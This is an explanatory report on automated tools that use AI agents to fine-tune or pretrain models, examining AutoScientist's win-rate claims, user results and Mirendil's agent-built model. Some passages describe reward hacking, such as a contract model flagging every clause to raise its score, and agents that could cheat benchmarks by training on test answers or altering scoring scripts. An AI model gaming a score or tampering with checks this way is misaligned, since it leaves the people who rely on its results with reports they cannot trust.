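# Automated training tools for AI models and the commercial push toward self-directed model development

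## How models are trained and which steps can be automated

Automated training tools are software products that use AI agents to do part of the work of training another AI model. The agents pick the data, set up the training runs, read the scores and try again. For example, a company with several thousand old supplier contracts and no machine-learning staff might want a model to read its contracts and flag unusual terms. A vendor could offer to take the files and return a trained model, with nobody supervising the process.

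Here, an AI agent is a language model that can write and run code, read the output and choose its next action. How much of model training such an agent can do depends on the tasks involved, most of which involve making decisions.

### From raw text to a released model

The first choice is whether to train a model at all. *The Smol Training Playbook*, a guide from Hugging Face, which hosts open models, describes a common way to start badly. A team gets a hundred GPUs (the chips that do the training) for three months, picks a model size arbitrarily and assembles a dataset from whatever is available. Six months later it has a model that nobody uses. The contract company could instead use an existing product such as Astra for Law, which OpenAI launched in September 2026 and which combines its GPT-6 Astra model with legal settings, tools and a search index. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported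 in Business Standard's *OpenAI's Astra for Law*, it answered 54% of 200 legal research questions correctly, compared with 38.7% for GPT-6 Astra with ordinary web search. Ivo, a legal-software company, chose to train a contract model, which anyone can download, according to LawFuel's *Ivo Becomes The First Legal AI Company to Publish a Free Open-Source* (2026).

A team that trains its own model has to decide which data to include. Microsoft AI (2026) used no text generated by language models in the first stage of training MAI-Thinking-1, and tried to remove AI-written material from the data it had collected. It also avoided open-source training datasets and filtered out common machine-learning databases, which helps keep test questions out of the training text. Each of these rules reduces the amount of training data. Checking whether a rule is worth the lost data is expensive, because a reliable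 check requires training the model twice, once with the rule and once without it.

Pretraining comes next and is usually the most expensive stage. The model reads a very large dataset and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. If it gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, which is about 1.39 when *p* is 0.25 and 0.69 when *p* is 0.5. Training lowers the average loss by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The average loss on text held out from training is called the validation loss. People choose the model's size, the mixture of data and the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) largely before the run starts, and a mistake may show only after most of the money has been spent. Microsoft AI added a middle stage with more science, mathematics and code. It writes that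 these early stages give a model "broad predictive competence and knowledge" but don't determine how it will behave; given half a contract, a model fresh from pretraining will tend to write the other half.

Everything after pretraining is called post-training. Its simplest form is fine-tuning, in which the model trains further on a smaller set of examples, such as contract clauses paired with a lawyer's comments. LoRA, a common way to save money on fine-tuning, leaves the original weights unchanged, trains two small matrices, and adds their product to the original weights. For a weight matrix *W* with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 25 million numbers. LoRA uses *W* + *BA*, where *B* might have 5,000 rows and 10 columns and *A* 10 rows and 5,000 columns, so it trains only 100,000 numbers.

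Two problems arise here, and fixing one can make the other worse. Axios' *Saving AI from catastrophic forgetting* (2019) describes overfitting as focusing on the particulars of past experience and neglecting general concepts. For example, the model learns the phrasing of this company's old contracts and does poorly on a new supplier's. Belcic and Stryker's *What is catastrophic forgetting?* defines catastrophic forgetting as the loss of earlier tasks when a network trains on new ones. The contract model might get better at indemnity clauses and worse at arithmetic. *Catastrophic Forgetting*, a fact sheet from Norway's health directorate, Helsedirektoratet, lists updating every weight, having no access to the old data and overfitting to the new data among the causes. It suggests freezing some weights or mixing old data back in. If too many weights are frozen, though, the model barely learns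 the new task. The old data may also be unavailable, since a customer who adapts somebody else's model seldom has the text it was first trained on.

In reinforcement learning, the other main form of post-training, the model produces an answer, a scoring rule grades it, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. This method suits code because a computer can run the answer to check whether it works. Qwen (2026), the model team at Alibaba, trained Qwen3-Coder-Next on a large collection of synthetic coding tasks, each with an environment that executes the model's code. A computer can't test a contract by running it, so someone has to write a scoring rule that balances a lawyer's competing goals, such as catching risky clauses and avoiding false alarms. Suppose a contract has 40 clauses, 5 of them risky, and the reward is the number of risky clauses caught minus λ times the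 number of false alarms. A careful model that catches 3 risky clauses and raises no false alarms scores 3. A model that flags all 40 clauses is useless to the lawyer, but it scores 5 − 35λ, which is 1.5 if λ is 0.1 and 3.25 if λ is 0.05, so the lower λ puts it ahead of the careful model. This is a mild case of reward hacking, which means raising the measured score in a way that defeats its purpose.

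The labour involved in training explains why people want to automate it. Dettmers (2026), who helped build a family of open coding agents at the research institute Ai2, writes that making such agents normally takes reinforcement learning across hundreds of GPUs and large teams working on the data. His group had 32 GPUs and five researchers. Training data for these agents is also scarce. According to *daVinci-Dev* (2026), developers can mostly use only the records in which a coding agent got the right answer. Existing agents solve only a small share of the tasks, so most of the records are discarded before training begins, and experts charge a lot to write usable ones by hand. A weak base model also limits what post-training can achieve. To address this, Cursor, which makes a coding editor, used continued pretraining to add coding knowledge before large-scale reinforcement learning (*Composer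 2 Technical Report*, 2026).

To evaluate models, the team compares them on questions kept out of training, or asks a judge (a person or another model) which of two answers is better and reports the win rate, the share of comparisons that one model wins. Using the same test to pick the best of many versions makes the winner look better than it is. On a test of 100 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 70% will score within about 4.6 points of that two times out of three. If a team trains 50 such versions and their errors are independent, the top scorer will look about 10 points better than it is. A human team might try a dozen versions, but an automated tool can try hundreds, so it needs a separate test set that it has never used to choose between versions.

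The last and least technical decision is whether to release the model. Business Standard, citing Reuters, reports that in September 2026 Anthropic was evaluating the safety of its next model while weighing the cost of new models against profits ahead of a stock-market listing. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall them.

### Four degrees of automation

Products that promise automated training differ in how many of these decisions they take over. Four degrees are worth keeping apart.

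*Hired infrastructure* automates the running of a training job but not the decisions about how to train. The customer writes the training loop, supplies the data and defines the loss, while the service distributes the computation across its chips and restarts whatever crashes. Thinking Machines' *Tinker* is the clearest example. *Fine-Tuning Simplified* points out that other services take a customer's data and keep control of the loop. That is more convenient, but if the vendor's engineers wrote a fixed procedure in advance, they have made the decisions in the customer's place, and those decisions still aren't automated.

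In *recipe search*, a program chooses the training recipe, which includes the data mixture, method, learning rate and number of steps. Microsoft's *AutoAdapt* starts from a map of the possible steps. Its planner decides, for instance, whether to fine-tune the model or let it look up documents when answering a question, and a second component then tunes the settings within a fixed budget. The *AutoAdapt* paper describes agents that propose plans and others that criticise them, and a language model that estimates which settings will do well, so that most of them don't have to be run. Its developers report an average relative improvement in accuracy of 25% over earlier automated tools across ten tasks, equivalent to going from 40% correct to 50%.

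*Directed agents* run the research loop by proposing a change, training the model, measuring the result, and keeping or discarding the change. They can edit code and data, and a person sets the goal. The level of human supervision varies widely. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026) reports that at the startup Mirendil, a researcher chose which ideas to pursue and which results to trust while agents ran the experiments. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), a test of agents as model trainers, no human intervenes for ten hours, though people picked the starting model, the target and the time limit. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues likewise let agents at Anthropic propose and test their own ideas on a research problem that humans had set.

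In *self-directed model development*, AI systems choose and carry out most of the steps themselves, including what to build and whether the result is good enough to use. People often confuse this with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same work better. A self-directed system that built only models for reading contracts would not improve itself. A model can also change itself without directing its own development. In November 2026, researchers at the University of Illinois and five other American universities posted a preprint in which an open model with 27 billion weights edited some of them. The best edit raised its accuracy on held-out maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). The newspaper found no independent replication, three smaller versions either made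 no edit or broke themselves, and every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. The researchers, rather than the model, chose the task, the practice problems and the test.

### From lists of settings to editable code

Recipe search is the oldest of these ideas. Engineers have long written programs to choose hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training. The crudest method tries every combination, so five settings with four possible values each require 4⁵, or 1,024, training runs. Better methods fit a statistical model that takes little compute to the runs so far and use it to guess which settings to try next. Automated machine learning, or AutoML, extended the search to the choice of method and data preparation, and a related field searched over network layouts. In all of these approaches, the program could pick only from options that a person had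 written down.

Language models that write code removed the need for this list. *The AI Scientist* (2024) described a system that generated research ideas, designed experiments, and wrote and reviewed papers on small machine-learning problems. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents a later version that can work with or without human-provided code templates. One of its papers passed the first round of review at a conference workshop, though the workshop accepted 70% of submissions. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) cites two related projects, AIDE ("AI-driven exploration in the space of code") and autoresearch, an open project in which agents experiment with training a small model on a single GPU.

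*Let the Barbarians In*, published by SIGOPS and written by a group at Berkeley, describes the same shift in computer systems research, contrasting tuning a system's settings from outside with rewriting its code. A language model proposes a change to the program, an evaluator runs and scores it, a store keeps every attempt, and a selector feeds some of the earlier attempts into the next prompt. One of the problems was how to share work evenly among GPUs that serve a large model. The search arrived at an eighteenth-century method for allotting seats in Congress to states, which an engineer would not have included in a list of reasonable settings for a load balancer. The method contributed to a thirteenfold speedup over the baseline.

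The Berkeley group reports that most of its solutions took under eight hours and cost less than $30, because a simulator could score each attempt for almost nothing. It calls this kind of search prohibitively expensive for problems that need large-scale training or hours of GPU time per attempt. Model training is such a problem, so training agents work mostly with small models and short runs, in the hope that the findings carry over to large ones. Even these smaller experiments can take a lot of computing. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two coding agents tried to reduce the number of steps that a small language model needs to reach a target validation loss. They could change only the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight changes), schedules, starting values and some hyperparameters. After about 10,000 runs and 14,000 GPU-hours, the better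 agent had cut the human baseline of 2,990 steps by 2%, to 2,930.

Editable code also opened up ways to cheat. A program that picks a learning rate from a list can't access the test, but an agent with full access to the machine could train on the test answers, alter the scoring script or submit somebody else's finished model. The rules of PostTrainBench, as quoted by Clark (2026) in *ImportAI 449*, forbid all three. For the contract company, this may be the most practical difference between the degrees of automation. Recipe search and a directed agent can both produce a mediocre model, but the agent can also get that model an excellent score by cheating.

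Since then, researchers have automated post-training piece by piece. *RSI-Prime* (2026) sorts the recent systems by what they explore: DataMaster and ANDES find or synthesise data, while TREX organises experiments as a tree and branches out into new training approaches. Much of the progress has come from giving agents better tools and instructions. *AutoTrainess* (2026) packages human experience of planning, data preparation, training and evaluation as instructions that an agent can call on. Agents given these instructions beat agents with only a command line on PostTrainBench, so some of their apparent skill comes from people. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) similarly objects that the ability to train models lies in the workflow and not in the agent's own weights. To address this, it turns recent research papers into practice environments, starting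 from 281 tasks, records frontier models working in them, and fine-tunes agents on the recordings.

### What "frontier" means in this market

Strictly speaking, a frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the best capability available at the time. Sellers and investors use "frontier" more loosely. Austin, in *Adaption AutoScientist*, a launch listing for an automated training product, complains that fewer than a thousand people know how to shape a frontier model, but the tests in the listing used DeepSeek, Llama and Gemma, which are open-weight models, meaning anyone can download their trained parameters and train them further. Contrary Research uses "frontier-scale" to refer to size when it describes fine-tuning open-weight models of up to 200 billion parameters. Together AI (2026), announcing its partnership with Adaption, applies "frontier" to techniques that frontier labs usually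 keep to themselves. Kleiner Perkins, an investor in Mirendil, applies the word to both the company and its models.

Most products in this market adapt an open-weight model. The model's developer has already paid for pretraining and made the choices that are hardest to undo, so the tool handles only the later steps. That may be all the contract company needs. But successfully adapting a model is weak evidence that the same tool could help train a frontier model. Frontier training starts from untrained weights, and a single failed run can cost more than the customer's whole project. The best models are also mostly closed, so outside customers get them as a configured product, such as Astra for Law, or through a fine-tuning service whose training loop the provider controls.

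### The kinds of evidence

Most claims about automated training come from the companies that sell it. A vendor's test can show that a product beat a particular baseline on tasks the vendor chose, but it is almost useless for predicting how often the product fails elsewhere. When a startup says that agents built a whole model, outsiders can examine the model if the company shares it. They have to trust the company's account of how the work was divided between agents and staff, unless it publishes its logs.

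Open projects publish their logs, so readers can count failed runs as well as successes, but nearly all of these projects work at small scale. Benchmarks give every agent the same task and budget, which makes comparisons fair but narrow, because ten hours on one GPU is a poor substitute for months of pretraining. The large laboratories have the most important records, which show agents working on frontier models, and they decide which ones to release.

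Economists have used models to study whether automated research would speed itself up. These models are good at showing which assumptions determine the answer, but the assumptions still need to be measured. Safety experiments can establish that an agent will cheat or bypass its limits under conditions the experimenters set up. Incidents prove that this has happened in practice, but they give no rate without a count of the uneventful runs. Laws and company commitments show what developers must do or have promised to do, though outsiders can seldom check whether they comply.

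## Company tests of automated fine-tuning products

On 13 May 2026, Adaption, a San Francisco startup, launched AutoScientist, a product that fine-tunes an open-weight model on a customer's dataset and returns the model with a score. Other companies sell parts of the same service. AutoScientist is the most useful to examine closely because readers can compare the company's test with results that some users have published, including bad ones.

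Sara Hooker and Sudip Roy founded Adaption after working at Google and then at Cohere, a Canadian AI company. Observer's *Sara Hooker Raises $50M to Challenge A.I.’s Conventional Wisdom* (2026) reports that they raised $50 million on the premise that efficient training methods, rather than ever more data and energy, will produce the best models. The company also wants to explore "gradient-free learning". Ordinary training calculates a gradient, which shows how to move each weight to reduce the model's error, and gradient-free methods are meant to avoid that calculation. AutoScientist uses a new program to set up training runs, but the training itself is more conventional. The runs that users have published list a learning rate and a cap on gradient size, and they train LoRA matrices in the usual way.

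### Searching over data and settings together

In *Adaption Labs — Gradient-Free Continual Learning*, a talk from about a month after the launch, Hooker (2026) describes a loop that runs from the data through training and makes different choices for different fields. Her team found that an agent had to control the quality of the data as well as generate it, and then choose training settings that suited the data it had changed. The agent uses what it learns while preparing the data, along with experience it has built up in the same field, to inform the training.

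This matters when the best recipe depends on the data. Suppose the contract company's original clauses produce a model with a win rate of 52% at a low learning rate and 55% at a high one, while rewritten clauses produce 61% at the low learning rate and 49% at the high one. A team that tunes the learning rate on the original clauses picks the high one. When it then tries the rewritten clauses at that learning rate, the win rate drops to 49%, so it goes back to the originals and finishes with 55%. It never tests the rewritten clauses at the low learning rate, which would have given 61%.

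The drawback of a joint search is its size. Twenty versions of a dataset and fifty recipes make 1,000 combinations, and each one requires a training run. A tool can try only a few of them, so it has to choose good starting points, and the obvious way to do that is to use results from earlier runs. Hooker argues that an automated process has an advantage here because individual researchers tend to know a few families of models well, while a program can collect results across all of them.

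AutoScientist also changes many settings at once. Hooker says researchers are often reluctant to do this because an experiment that changes one thing is much easier to interpret. If a run changes the data mixture, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, and the score rises by five points, nobody can tell which change helped, and one of them may even have done harm. A customer who only wants a working model might not care why the score rose, but the explanation becomes important once the model fails.

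The settings that AutoScientist's search chooses look ordinary. *Adaptive Math 2*, the published page for a maths model made with the product, lists them all. The training starts from Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight Meta model with 109 billion parameters. It uses LoRA matrices of rank 16 (16 columns in one matrix and 16 rows in the other) and makes five passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.00005. A user who built a marketing model from Llama 3.3, another Meta model, got the same rank, two passes, and twice the learning rate. An engineer who had fine-tuned a few models might well have started with either set of settings. If AutoScientist beats such an engineer by a wide margin, much of the advantage probably comes from the data or from how many combinations it tries.

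Adaption has not published the details of AutoScientist's search. *Adaptive Math 2* gives the final recipe but not the ones AutoScientist rejected, so a reader can't see how much searching it took or whether the second-best recipe was almost as good. When somebody at the talk asked about plans to open-source the settings, Hooker pointed to the trial version and said Adaption was offering free GPUs.

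AutoScientist's stopping rule is public and affects how to read its scores. According to Hooker, the system could at first stop as soon as a model's win rate passed 60%, which is why the win rates she showed were all somewhat above that number. They improved further once Adaption removed the rule. Adaption now says the loop runs until quality levels off. At least some users also have a limit on the number of attempts, since one published run ended after five iterations out of five.

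### The launch test

Adaption tested AutoScientist in eight fields, with datasets of 5,000 to 100,000 examples, on open-weight models that Together AI hosts for fine-tuning. The company did the evaluations in-house. The average win rate was 64% for AutoScientist and 48% for settings chosen by Adaption's researchers.

Descriptions of this result differ. The gap between 48% and 64% is 16 percentage points, a relative gain of about 33%. In the launch listing, Austin writes that AutoScientist "outperforms human AI researchers by 35% on average". Press coverage of the launch said that win rates had more than doubled.

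The 35% gain is compatible with the averages of 64% and 48%. Rounding could explain it, since 64.4 and 47.6 would appear as 64 and 48, and 64.4/47.6 is 1.35. The 35% could also come from calculating the relative gain in each field first and then averaging those gains. For example, if there were only two fields, AutoScientist might have scored 62% against 42% in one and 66% against 54% in the other. The average scores would be 64% and 48%, but the relative gains would be 48% and 22%, which average 35%.

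"More than doubled" is inconsistent with these figures, since doubling 48% gives 96%. Perhaps somebody compared the trained model's share of wins with the starting model's. By that measure, a 73% win rate is 2.7 times the starting model's 27%, but any win rate below 66.7% falls short of double, and 64% is only 1.8 times 36%. The phrase might be true of particular runs, but it isn't true of the average.

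A more serious problem is that it is unclear which model the win rates were measured against. The 64% and 48% can't be the two sides of one comparison, because they add up to 112%, so AutoScientist's models and the researchers' models must both have been compared with something else. The product's win rates are usually measured against the base model, which is the starting model before fine-tuning. *Adaptive Math 2* and *HR Management QA*, a personnel-management model made with the same tool, both report their scores in a column headed "Win rate vs. base model". If the launch test also used the base model, which seems likely, then the researchers' fine-tuning made the models slightly worse on average.

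That is a weak baseline. A researcher who left the model unchanged would score 50%, since a model compared with itself wins half the time if ties count as half. Measured against that 50%, AutoScientist's gain is 14 points, or 28%. A careful team would also be unlikely to deliver a model that loses to the one it started from. The team would notice the score and either change the settings and try again or advise the customer against fine-tuning.

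Fine-tuning often makes models worse because a few thousand new examples can easily damage behaviors instilled by the developer's post-training, so the 48% is believable as the average of a first attempt. But if 48% was the average of first attempts and 64% the average of a search, the test compared a single attempt with repeated attempts as much as it compared people with a program. Hooker's account of the test omits how many attempts the researchers had, how much computing each side used, and whether the researchers trained on the original data or on AutoScientist's improved version.

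Adaption could have compared AutoScientist's models directly with the researchers' models. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from game results, gives a rough estimate of the outcome. It assumes that each player has a fixed strength and uses odds, meaning wins divided by losses. AutoScientist's odds against the starting model are 64/36, or 1.78, and the researchers' are 48/52, or 0.92. The ratio of these odds is 1.93, so AutoScientist's models should win 1.93/2.93 of the direct contests, or about 66%. The estimate can be wrong when a judge uses different criteria for different pairs, which is one reason to run the direct test.

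Random error is less of a concern for the overall gap of 16 points. If each side had 200 comparisons per field, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 10 points for a single field and about 3.4 points for eight fields combined, both well below 16.

The stopping rule could have caused a different kind of error. For example, a version that truly beats the starting model 55% of the time has about a 7% chance of scoring above 60% by luck in a test of 200 comparisons. If the search produces ten such versions and their errors are independent, there is about a 50% chance that at least one passes, and the search then stops and reports a number above 60%. This could have inflated Adaption's figure if the final scores came from the comparisons that decided when to stop, rather than from a fresh set. Hooker's talk leaves unclear which were used.

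Hooker gives a reasonable explanation for using win rates. Adaption wants to cover everyday tasks whose answers a computer can't check, such as advice on a personnel problem. For these, a judge, often another language model, has to compare two answers. But a win rate measures only how often the judge prefers one answer, not by how much. A model that words its answers slightly better in 64% of cases gets the same score as one that avoids a disastrous error in 64% of cases. The contract company would want to know how many risky clauses the model missed.

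### What users found

Adaption ran a public challenge for users of AutoScientist, and several people have posted their models with scores. The results reported below are all win rates against the starting model.

| Field | Training examples | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | about 30,000 | 95% on the user's own data, 84% on wider marketing tasks |
| Personnel (*HR Management QA*) | 1,254 | 73% |
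| Maths (*Adaptive Math 2*) | 1,306 | 66% |
| Crypto signals | 27,965 | 52.56% |
| Medical reasoning, first attempt | 20,000 | 42% |
| Medical reasoning, second attempt | 60,000 | 38% |

Six scores from people who chose to publish them can't establish an average for the product, but they show that results vary far more than "35% on average" suggests and that more data doesn't guarantee a better model. The two runs with the least data did better than the crypto run and both medical runs, although each used far fewer than the launch test's minimum of 5,000 examples. The runs also differed in field and starting model, so these results don't show that small datasets are better.

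The crypto model is a good case for working out what a win rate can establish. It reads evidence about changes to blockchain software and recommends an action. The user calls the improvement over the starting model modest but real. To judge that, one needs a margin of error. For a win rate *p* from *n* independent comparisons, the 95% margin is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* at 0.5256, the margin has to be smaller than 0.0256 before the interval excludes 50%. Solving for *n* gives

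*n* > (1.96/0.0256)² × 0.5256 × 0.4744 ≈ 1,460.

The user doesn't report the number of comparisons. Without ties, the smallest number that gives 52.56% is 78, with 41 wins. With 78 comparisons, the interval would run from about 41% to 64%, and the model could easily be worse than the one it started from. The medical user's test had 200 comparisons.

Even 1,460 comparisons might not be enough to show an improvement. The score belongs to the best checkpoint (a saved version of the model) after five iterations. If all five versions were exactly as good as the starting model, and the user picked the best one with the same comparisons that produced the score, the winner would still average about 51.5% with 1,460 comparisons and about 56.6% with 78. The comparisons may also not be independent. The user began with about 272 distinct signals, which the platform expanded into nearly 28,000 training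 rows, or roughly 100 for each signal. If the test questions are variations on the same signals, many of the comparisons are near-repeats. With 272 truly independent comparisons, the margin of error is about 6 points, more than twice the gain. It is therefore unknown whether this model improved.

The medical model got worse. The user trained a small Qwen model, with 0.8 billion parameters, on medical questions with long step-by-step answers, after AutoScientist's platform had raised the data's quality score by 30%. On 200 held-out questions, the Gemini model used as a judge preferred the original model 58% of the time. The margin of error is about 7 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Loss on the training text fell from 2.27 to 1.19, so the probability the model assigned to the correct next token rose from about 10% to about 30%. On held-out text, the loss hardly moved after the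 first pass, from 1.559 to 1.525, or from 21% to 22% in probability. The user correctly identified this as overfitting.

For the second attempt, the user tripled the data, mixed in general-purpose examples to counter catastrophic forgetting, as the platform's guidance suggested, and trained for more steps with a higher peak learning rate. The tuned model's win rate against the untouched model fell from 42% to 38%, which is within the noise for tests of this size. The user blamed the higher learning rate and the extra steps, and concluded that the problem was structural, because training this small model on long answers makes it wordy and the judge prefers the original model's more concise answers. That might be right, but the second attempt changed at least four things at once, so it can't show which of them lowered the win rate.

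These runs also show that the platform's quality score for a dataset is a poor guide to the finished model's performance. The crypto and marketing runs both used data with the top grade, A, but one model's performance barely changed, while the other model won 95% of its comparisons.

The marketing result is less impressive than it looks because the user generated the training answers with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The Llama model learned to answer in a similar way, and the test on the user's own data favored such answers. The same problem applies to much of this market. On marketing tasks from outside that dataset, the win rate dropped from 95% to 84%, which is still a large gain and better evidence of improvement. Neither test shows whether the trained model is better than GPT-OSS-120B, which the user already had.

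The maths model's 66% win rate raises a similar doubt, because it could come mainly from better presentation, even if the model solves no problems that it couldn't solve before. One of the sample problems is to solve 4*x* − 9 = 19, which Llama 4 Scout could almost certainly do before any fine-tuning. The dataset aims at clear teaching explanations, and a judge may well have preferred them. A table of right and wrong answers would have shown whether the model solved more problems, and such a table is easy to make in maths, unlike in personnel management.

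### How other services divide the work

Buyers of automated fine-tuning have other options, which differ in who makes the decisions. With Tinker, Thinking Machines' service for running training jobs, the customer makes every change. CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs, moved into the same business in 2025 when it bought OpenPipe, which makes tools for training agents with reinforcement learning. Oumi publishes an open-source training library that customers can run on their own machines, so they can keep the weights in-house. If the customer chooses the training recipe, these vendors need to show that jobs finish at a reasonable price, but not that their products choose good recipes.

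Vendors of automated fine-tuning tools have to prove that their tools make good choices, but there is no agreed way to do that. Microsoft reports that AutoAdapt improves accuracy by 25% over other automated tools, while AutoScientist's 35% gain is in win rate over settings chosen by people. The two figures can't be ranked against each other because they use different measures and different baselines. A fair comparison would give both tools the same data, starting model and computing budget, and would include the untuned model and a competent engineer's results as baselines.

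AutoScientist leaves its users some control. The marketing user ran the configuration AutoScientist selected, while the medical user went back and changed the recipe. Users can also take the results with them. Challenge participants published their LoRA matrices on Hugging Face for anyone to download. These matrices work only with the starting model, whose licence still applies, but a customer who has them can move to another host. Hooker says she intends people to control their own models, whether they run them locally, privately or inside a company.

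The main argument for reducing human supervision is that it saves time. If a search needs 100 runs and a busy engineer takes half a day to approve each one, the approvals alone take 50 days. People also bring their own habits to the job, as Hooker points out, and may refuse to try a combination that would have worked.

Supervision is useful because someone has to notice when the score no longer measures what the customer wants. A program that aims for a win rate above 60% will keep searching until it finds a model that reaches it, whether the model's answers win because they are correct or because they are short. The medical user looked at the two loss curves, read some of the answers and decided that the whole approach was wrong for a model this small. That decision was more useful than ten more recipes would have been, and it didn't require approving each run. For most customers, it probably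 makes sense to let the program choose the settings freely and have a person who knows the field write the test, read a sample of answers and decide whether to use the model. The contract company would need a lawyer to do this but might not need an engineer.

A person also has to consider what the model has lost, because fine-tuning can weaken its safeguards even when nobody intends it, and a win rate on contract questions doesn't measure that. Some users will weaken safeguards deliberately. When an audience member asked Hooker about people who adapt a safe model into an unsafe one, she agreed that wider access to such tools carries real risk, but added that restricting access also has a drawback, because it decides who gets to take part. She didn't propose a technical way to prevent misuse.

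### The business of selling expertise

These companies are selling a substitute for scarce staff. Hooker estimates that fewer than 5,000 people in the world know how to train frontier models at scale. That is higher than the launch listing's figure but still too few for every hospital and law firm to hire one. She describes much of their expertise as knowledge of configurations that apprentices pick up from one another, which a program could learn by trying many configurations. Interest in AutoScientist has been strongest in medicine and science, followed by law and code.

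Many customers lack computing power as well as expertise. Hooker illustrates this with an imaginary offer of a free training agent to anyone who brings 10,000 GPUs. Adaption therefore gave away computing during the trial. It can't do so forever, and whoever pays for the GPUs influences how long a search runs. While the vendor pays, it saves money with a rule that stops the search at 60%. If the customer pays by the hour, the vendor earns more from a longer search, even when the last few runs don't improve the score. Customers should ask to see how the score changed with each attempt.

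It also isn't clear what would keep customers from leaving, since they can take their models with them. The most valuable thing Adaption accumulates may be its record of which recipes worked on which data. If so, each customer's runs make the tool a little better for the next customer, who might be a competitor. A law firm could reasonably ask what the tool retains from the firm's contracts after the job ends.

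The largest commercial risk comes from general-purpose models. Hooker told Observer that no frontier laboratory would quadruple the size of its model in the next year, which would leave more room for companies that adapt smaller ones. In her later talk she limited the claim to the current architecture and accepted that frontier models remain large. But she also argues that better data and post-training now bring larger gains than size does, and frontier laboratories can use those methods too, so their models could keep improving without growing. An audience member said that small models are often trained on the answers of larger ones, so cheap customised models may continue to depend on somebody else's expensive model. The marketing run, for example, used training answers from GPT-OSS-120B.

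None of the published win rates compares AutoScientist's models with the best general model a customer could pay to use. Suppose, as an invented example, that such a model beats the original open-weight model 85% of the time, which is odds of 5.67. An AutoScientist model with the average win rate of 64% has odds of 1.78. By the Bradley–Terry calculation, it would win only 1.78/(1.78 + 5.67), or about 24%, of its contests with the general model. The general model's true win rate will differ from field to field. A company might still accept the weaker model because it costs less to run or because the company's contracts can't leave its servers. If neither reason applies, the contract company should test a general model on its own contracts before paying anyone to train one.

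## Company demonstrations of AI agents building whole models

Fine-tuning tools such as AutoScientist start from a model that someone else has pretrained. Mirendil, an American startup, claims that agents can also do most of the work of pretraining. According to Mirendil (2026), one researcher working with agents pretrained a coding model, Mirendil-Base, from scratch in three and a half months with less than $10 million of computing.

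### One researcher and many agents

Much of a pretraining project is preparation. Before starting the long final run, the team trains small models on different mixtures of data, finds out which choices lower the validation loss, and estimates whether those choices will still help at full size. These experiments are short and numerous, and each one produces a score, so they suit agents better than the final run does.

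At Mirendil, the agents ran the experiments and worked out why some failed, while the researcher decided which ideas to pursue and which results to trust. Results can be hard to judge. For example, if an agent finds that adding programming tutorials to the training data lowers the loss on held-out code by 3%, the model may have learned something from the tutorials, or the tutorials may contain copies of the held-out code. An agent instructed to lower the loss has little reason to look for copies, and if the researcher misses them, the mistake goes into the final run.

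The company says agents wrote more than 99% of the project's code, according to MoveTheNeedle.news. That is a poor measure of their share of the work, because agents write a lot of code that is used only once, such as scripts to plot a graph or convert a file. Suppose the agents write 200,000 lines and the researcher writes 1,500, so the agents' share is 99.3%. If the final run uses only 10,000 of the combined 201,500 lines, and the researcher wrote 1,000 of those, the agents wrote 90% of the code that produced the model. Neither percentage reflects the importance of choosing the data or model size. That choice may take one line to write, but a bad one can ruin the whole run.

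The compute figure is more informative because it covers the agents' own usage, the data processing and the preliminary experiments as well as the final run. Developers sometimes quote only the final run, which leaves out the cost of their failed attempts. The figure excludes the researcher's pay and any earlier spending on the software that coordinates the agents.

### The test of the base model

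Mirendil ran its own test of five models on code from seven outside repositories, and Mirendil-Base had the second-best average. Developers often measure a base model's loss on real code this way because such a model can't yet follow instructions reliably.

Models split text into tokens differently, so a fair ranking has to compare their loss per character or byte rather than per token. For example, one model's tokens might average four characters, with a loss of 1.00 per token, while another's average three characters, with a loss of 0.90. The second model has the lower loss per token, but its loss per character is 0.30 and the first model's is 0.25, so the first model predicts the code better.

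If Mirendil did that, second place is good evidence that the agents' code worked, because a botched pretraining run would be unlikely to beat three other models. It's weaker evidence about how good the model is. A rank doesn't show how far the model was from first or third place, and a company that runs its own test can usually choose the competitors. Any of the five models may also have trained on old public repositories, so a fairer test would use code written after all five finished training.

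A model may also predict code well without being able to fix it. Most of a program is routine, so a model can reach a low average loss by predicting the routine parts well. But a bug fix may depend on a single token, such as "<" where the programmer needed "<=". MoveTheNeedle.news similarly says that testing whether the model can deliver working fixes would take a different evaluation.

### How much time the agents saved

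Mirendil's project used three and a half months of one researcher's time. No team did the same project without agents, so any estimate of the labour saved depends on a guess about how long that would have taken. If it would have taken ten people six months, or 60 person-months, the agents cut the labour by a factor of 17. If three very good engineers could have done it in four months, the factor is 3.4. The demonstration provides no evidence about which guess is closer.

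Agents cut the total cost of a project by a smaller percentage than they cut its labour costs. Suppose that each member of the ten-person team costs $1 million a year and that computing costs $10 million either way. The team's project would cost $15 million and the single researcher's about $10.3 million. Labour costs fall by 94%, but the total falls by only 31%. Agents would save more if they also chose better experiments and so needed less computing, and less if they ran many pointless ones, which is easy when nobody has to write the code by hand.

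The low compute cost is also weak evidence of what the agents contributed, because other small companies report cheap pretraining and attribute it to other causes. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) attributes its savings to a more efficient training recipe that the company improved over time. Magic reports that it matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open-weight model, for about $0.5 million, then spent about $4 million on a larger run that beat every public open base model on perplexity (*e* raised to the power of the loss). Mirendil's researcher may likewise have known a good recipe. The founders had worked on Google's Gemini models, and an expert with ordinary tools might have achieved the same result with $10 million.

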